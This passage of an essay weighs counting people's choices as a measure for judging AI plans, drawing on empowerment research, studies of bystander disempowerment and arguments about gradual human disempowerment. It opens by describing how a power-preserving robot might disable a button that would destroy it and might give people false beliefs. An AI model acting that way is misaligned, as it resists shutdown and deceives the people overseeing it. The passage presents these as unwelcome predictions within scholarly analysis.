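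Some of the predicted behaviour is less welcome. The robot would usually let people pause it, but it might disable a button that destroyed it, because losing its help would permanently reduce people's power. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them reach their goals. Reviewers who value honesty or the ability to shut down AI systems for its own sake would have to require it separately.

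It also matters whose choices the system protects. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) generated 400 small grid layouts, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user. They counted the bystander as disempowered if her actions affected the future less than they would have with an assistant acting at random. She was disempowered in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do and how they had trained it.

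Both extremes came from assistants that could move any box and briefly freeze the bystander. An assistant trained to infer the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts, probably because it treated her movements as interference. One trained to increase the user's empowerment disempowered her in 27%. Yang and colleagues then tried adding the two people's empowerment together. In 106 layouts where the bystander had been disempowered, this increased her empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The layouts are five-by-five grids and the measure covers only three steps ahead, so the percentages are weak evidence about real societies. But the tradeoff between people's choices seems general. For example, a community that stops its members from sharing memories of outsiders protects the outsiders' choices by limiting its members'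 choices.

Researchers have recently applied empowerment to larger environments, such as the survival game Crafter. In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents that maximised their own empowerment learned to gather resources and build a house in the game. The same measure could therefore lead a system to help people or to accumulate resources, depending on whose empowerment it maximises.

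### Which options count

The most serious objection to counting choices is that some options matter more than others. Fifty kinds of toothpaste don't make up for losing the right to choose a career. Reviewers could weight options by how good they are, but then they would have to make the judgment that counting was supposed to replace.

Leaving out the weights doesn't avoid this, because someone still has to decide what counts as one option. Suppose the shared-memory plan lets a person choose any 10 of 1,000 memories to receive. There are about $2.6\times 10^{23}$ possible selections, or 78 bits of choice. Whether to keep a private mind is a yes-or-no choice, worth 1 bit. A reviewer who counts this way will conclude that the plan greatly increases freedom, even though it removes the option she was worried about losing, that of keeping a private mind. If she groups the memories into "pleasant"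 and "unpleasant", most of the gain disappears.

Heitzig and Potham warn that a badly chosen set of goals, or a world model with the wrong level of detail, could lead a system to convenient but mistaken conclusions. They also suggest that a system could learn which goals people are likely to have and give those more weight. This would probably make the system more useful, but in an unfamiliar world it again raises the question of whose goals to use. A choice measure is also an indicator, so searching for the highest score will favour plans that it overrates. This is one reason their robot maximises power only softly, which means it often takes good actions but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one.

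Reviewers may still need only rough weights. People who disagree about privacy can agree that being able to leave a marriage, question an official or refuse a medical procedure matters more than choosing a toothpaste. With a short list of such important choices, reviewers would catch many bad plans. The list works less well when a plan replaces an important choice with one that nobody has had before, and the reviewers don't know how important the new one is.

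Some open options are also terrible. A society that can do anything can start a nuclear war or hand power to a tyrant. A measure that looks far enough ahead already counts against these options, because using them would close nearly all the others. Even a small risk adds up over a long reflection. If a society has a 0.1% chance each year of making a mistake it can't recover from, its chance of getting through a thousand years is

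$$0.999^{1000}\approx 37\%$$

Keeping every option open can therefore be a poor way to preserve choice. A society may need to lock in a few prohibitions, such as a ban on weapons that could kill everyone. Such a ban is easiest to defend when people with very different values agree on it and it leaves most other futures possible. A permanent ban on memory exchange is harder to defend because it would close off a future that some people might reasonably want.

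Other terrible options harm individuals without taking many choices away from anyone else. A person might be free to sell herself into slavery or, under the shared-memory plan, to erase her own memories. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to give someone the means to harm herself only if she probably won't use them that way. That seems sensible for a kitchen knife, but with an unfamiliar practice the robot would first have to determine which uses are harmful, and people might disagree about whether erasing a memory is.

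### Formal choices without real influence

People can also formally keep their choices while losing the power that makes those choices matter. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen without any AI system seizing control. People influence governments and economies partly through explicit choices, such as voting and shopping. They also have influence because states need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers. About 60% of American national income pays for labour.

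If AI systems do most of this work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose to competitors. Governments funded by taxes on AI companies will have less reason to listen to citizens, as states that live on oil revenue often do now. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to tell them what laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Security forces made up of machines would not refuse orders, and protest would achieve less.

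Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to get even food, land and energy. Reviewers looking at satisfaction and income would probably notice absolute disempowerment but could easily approve an outcome with relative disempowerment.

They also explain why fixing one institution may weaken another. If people lose their wages, a state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes. A society could become locked into this arrangement even if the law still allowed people to change course.

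Not everyone finds this likely. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the convincing versions depend either on AI systems that don't do what people want or on a few people taking power from everyone else. Citizens with loyal AI advisers could invest their money well and see what was happening. This reply is strong if the advisers serve individual citizens, but weaker if they serve ministries and companies, which have interests of their own. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. But that history supports the sceptics in one way, because English kings lost power openly, in part when Parliament fought Charles I in a civil war and executed him.

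Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related criticism that these scenarios include feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest movements and political conflict. People might react strongly to what they expect from AI long before it arrives. If he is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but people might still lose the conflict, especially after states stopped needing their labour.

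The dispute matters less for reviewers with an accurate planner than for forecasters, because the reviewers can ask the planner what would happen. It is better to ask what would happen if people came to want something different than to ask only whether they can vote. For example, if 70% of people in the shared-memory world wanted private minds again, would they get them, and how long would it take? If the planner predicts that they would vote for private minds and nothing would change, they have a formal choice but no real influence. The question has an answer even if nobody would ever want private minds, because the planner can predict what would happen if they did.

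Yang and colleagues make a similar distinction in their grids, where a state can remain reachable even when the bystander's own actions no longer determine whether she reaches it. In the same way, people might get everything they ask for because an AI system happens to provide it, but have no way to get it if the system stopped.

### Outcomes that require commitment

A plan can also leave too many choices open. Parents can't raise a child well if they might give the child back next month, and a treaty that either side can leave at any time won't persuade either side to disarm. If people could withdraw every memory they had shared, others might never trust or rely on them enough to become close. The reversible version of the shared-memory plan might then be safer than the full version but lack the closeness that made the plan attractive.

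Giving up one choice sometimes creates others. Heitzig and Potham predict that their robot would commit to responding to people's commands in fixed ways, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. Countries that disarm can spend the money they save on schools. A measure that includes these later choices can favour commitment. But it can't explain all the value of commitment, because some people want to promise to stay with someone even if that leaves them with fewer options.

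Reviewers should probably be more willing to let people make such promises for themselves than for others. Two adults who permanently join their memories may accept the loss of their own privacy, but a sixty-year programme takes away the privacy of people who are not yet born.
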